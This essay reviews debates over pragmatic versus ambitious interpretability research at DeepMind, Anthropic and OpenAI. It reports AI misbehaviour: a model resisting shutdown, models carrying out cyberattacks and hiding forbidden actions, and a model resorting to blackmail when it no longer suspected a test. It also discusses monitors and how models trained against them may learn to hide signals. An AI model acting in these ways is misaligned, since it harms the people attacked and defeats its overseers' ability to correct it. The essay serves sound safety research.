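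Nanda and colleagues say it is fine to choose the task after the exploration. This makes discovery easier but weakens the test. A researcher who tries ten tasks and reports only the one that worked may be reporting a chance result, just as testing many voxels in an fMRI scan of a dead salmon can turn up apparent brain activity. Researchers could address this problem by reporting every task they tried or by repeating the successful one on another model.

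### Anthropic changes its priorities

A year later, Anthropic's team made a similar move. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team had mainly tried to fully understand neural networks by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Interpretability could be useful because people may soon learn less about models' reasoning from what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also done real harm, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was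 "thinking" at the time.

The team still does some basic science on how models think and how training generalises. Studying generalisation has an obvious practical use, since Lindsey reports that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on this in production, though the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Less than a month before 2027, Anthropic was therefore still well short of the goal Amodei had announced. It is too early to judge his bet on 2030 to 2035.

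The update also shows that a method's usefulness depends on the alternatives. DeepMind could easily explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown because the model had written down its reasoning. If models stop doing this, a probe that wasn't worth using could become the best monitor available without becoming more accurate. A poor result against a baseline in 2025 may therefore not hold for later models.

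### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied to the DeepMind team within days, writing in a personal capacity. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) gives two reasons to keep trying to understand networks fully.

First, behaviour often can't distinguish between hypotheses, such as whether or not a model is scheming. Gao compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information, but together they can be misleading. A proper debugger quickly exposes assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making.

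His second reason is that future AI will probably look very different from current models, and researchers who understand why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will fail. Without that understanding, they are like someone who fixes software by changing settings until it works and has no idea when it will break again.

Gao agrees that research needs feedback, but he thinks ambitious work already has it. He would replace a model's activations with ones predicted from written explanations, and see whether the model still performs well. For circuits, he would use causal scrubbing or a successor. According to Gao, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest versions of these tests, so researchers have to use weaker versions and gradually make them stricter.

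He offers some evidence of progress. The Mary and John circuit from 2022 contains over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team trained new models with very few connections, and could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Their circuits also passed a somewhat stricter test. The team replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over general text, not just over examples of the task. The comparison is uneven, because these networks were designed to be easy to interpret. Gao expects his team can extend the approach to existing models, but this is a guess.

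A commenter sympathetic to the pragmatists doubted that the goal was coherent. The commenter argued that no human could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network could change the answer. If good but uncertain answers are enough, the commenter added, it is unclear how the ambitious programme differs from the pragmatic one. The commenter seems right about certainty, but Gao's debugger and a single steering vector could still differ greatly in degree.

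### The case against looking for mechanisms

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, go further than the DeepMind team. They argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather, in which many weak interactions produce the overall behaviour. In their view, AI researchers should not expect to explain a model neuron by neuron, just as meteorologists do not track every molecule.

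They also argue that a leading model's weights take up terabytes, so it seems unlikely that its behaviour could be compressed into a paragraph. If it could, the model would probably not have needed to be so large. But an explanation doesn't have to fit into a paragraph. A long manual can be useful to someone who consults one page at a time. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford essay, adds that biologists have not given up on understanding organisms, even though nobody designed them and they should be harder to understand than a closed, deterministic network.

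Their point about rare cases is stronger. A short explanation has to leave out exceptions, and safety problems often arise in exceptional situations. In a small example from DeepMind's SAE probes, the information that the SAEs discarded made little difference until the prompts were unfamiliar.

Hendrycks and Hiscott then list methods that raised hopes and later disappointed, from saliency maps to SAEs. In one case, DeepMind researchers spent months finding components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for a task, but those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns on mechanistic interpretability as roughly nonexistent. That is too harsh, because they list only failures, and SAEs had already helped researchers discover that models represent whether they know facts about a person or place.

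They would prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering that Hendrycks helped develop. The goal is to control traits such as honesty without first working out the mechanism behind them. The steering vector for test recognition uses this approach, so the DeepMind team and Hendrycks have quite similar views on practical questions.

### What would change their minds

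The DeepMind team made a prediction about SAE probes and changed its plans when the prediction failed. It also says it would welcome a complex method from the ambitious programme if the method verifiably worked on an important task. Its broader claim, that the next researcher to enter the field should usually choose pragmatic work, is much harder to test because nobody can rerun the field's history. The best evidence against this claim would be that the methods that perform best on today's models regularly fail on later models, since choosing pragmatic work depends on proxy tasks predicting what will work later.

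Hendrycks and Hiscott want the field's track record to determine how much attention it gets. By that standard, a mechanistic method would be evidence against their view if it beat simple baselines on a large model and its findings held up on new data. They would presumably want several such cases, because they recommend planning as if the approach will fail.

Gao's position is the hardest to refute. Rising scores on strict tests would support it, but he takes scores of zero to show how much room there is for improvement. He admits that full understanding may be impossible but gives no date by which he would conclude that it is. He mentions a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018, as a possible milestone. If he attached a deadline and a required score to it, other people could judge whether the programme was making enough progress.

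Marks thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already, whereas Gao expects much of the value to come from understanding deep enough to replace guesswork. The work on Sonnet 4.5 supports Marks, because the researchers understood very little of what was happening in the model and still improved the test. But it doesn't refute Gao, who never denied that less ambitious methods can have more immediate value.

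### When a tool works for another reason

Success at a task can also mislead people about why a method worked. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more after the researchers subtracted the "this is a test" direction, perhaps because it no longer suspected a test. But the direction may have included something related to misbehaviour, and subtracting that may have caused the change. Nanda and colleagues raise this possibility but don't think it is what happened. They also report that several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail. Those vectors may have changed only what the model said about tests, or the "this is a test" direction may have done more than its label suggests.

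One could test this by subtracting the same direction in situations the model already represents as real. If the favoured explanation is right, the model's behaviour there should hardly change. Steering equally hard along unrelated directions would show how much of the misbehaviour comes from any disturbance of that strength.

Marks gives an example from his own work. He and his colleagues reduced the gender bias of a profession classifier by removing SAE features. They picked the features by inspecting them, so they did not need data that separated gender from profession. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than he thought, which made him less confident that the method would work on harder problems. He still thinks interpretability is most likely to be needed for such problems, where nobody has the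 data to isolate an unwanted concept.

The DeepMind probe's score is a good reason to use it as a filter, provided that no baseline that needs less compute does as well, as counting words nearly did in AxBench. To show that Gemma learned a concept of harmful intent, the probe would also have to score higher on Gemma than on a randomised Gemma, which serves as the null model, since Méloux and colleagues could read sentiment even from a random BERT.

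The difference matters for tools that translate activations into text. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the text can describe thoughts the model never had, and that nobody can trace a given sentence back to the part of the activation that produced it. A monitor might still catch more misbehaviour with such a tool than without it. But an investigator who quotes the text to explain why a model attacked a real system is making a causal claim, and the monitor's success rate is not enough to support it.

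Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only models that openly write "I should lie now", and they tell researchers to keep looking for ways a proxy could fail to measure progress toward the goal. They also no longer believe that working with a model's internals is inherently more rigorous than studying its outputs. They argue that rigour comes from trying to falsify an explanation and combining several kinds of evidence, a view they share with the people who want stricter scientific standards.

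### Work that pays off late

The other main worry is that short projects will crowd out slow ones. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* observed that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be used for, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to prove useful within ten years.

Nanda and colleagues concede that the most important insights may come from undirected work, and that some of the field should pursue it. They disagree among themselves about how much, but they think researchers already do too much undirected work because they enjoy it. They describe the two-week limit as a time to make a conscious decision, and accept that some work, such as designing new architectures, needs longer.

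The history of SAEs gives some support to judging interpretability by its usefulness. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and thinks it learned little in the first six months about whether they could give an interpretable account of any activation. Comparing them with a linear probe would have been quick. But Cammarata needed months of looking at neurons to come to think they are mostly interpretable. He might have passed a check after two weeks, since the policy lets people continue if they see signs of progress, but that would have depended on who was judging.

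The policy also puts small models at a disadvantage. Nanda and colleagues hold projects on toy models and GPT-2 small to a higher standard because these models' quirks may not carry over to leading models. In small networks, though, researchers have been able to list every circuit, prove guarantees about accuracy and discover that a convincing explanation was wrong. Such work can meet the higher standard if it shows that a method is unreliable, because a method that fails when the answer is known deserves less trust when the answer is unknown.

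Another commenter on Gao's essay gave a safety reason for keeping the slower programme. If developers train a model to avoid triggering a monitor, the model may learn to hide the signal instead of changing its behaviour. Using the monitor only to choose between finished models delays this problem but may not prevent it. The commenter expects deeper understanding to be harder to evade and to help developers correct the cause. Researchers could test this by training current models against a simple probe and against a detailed circuit, then comparing how soon each stops detecting the behaviour.
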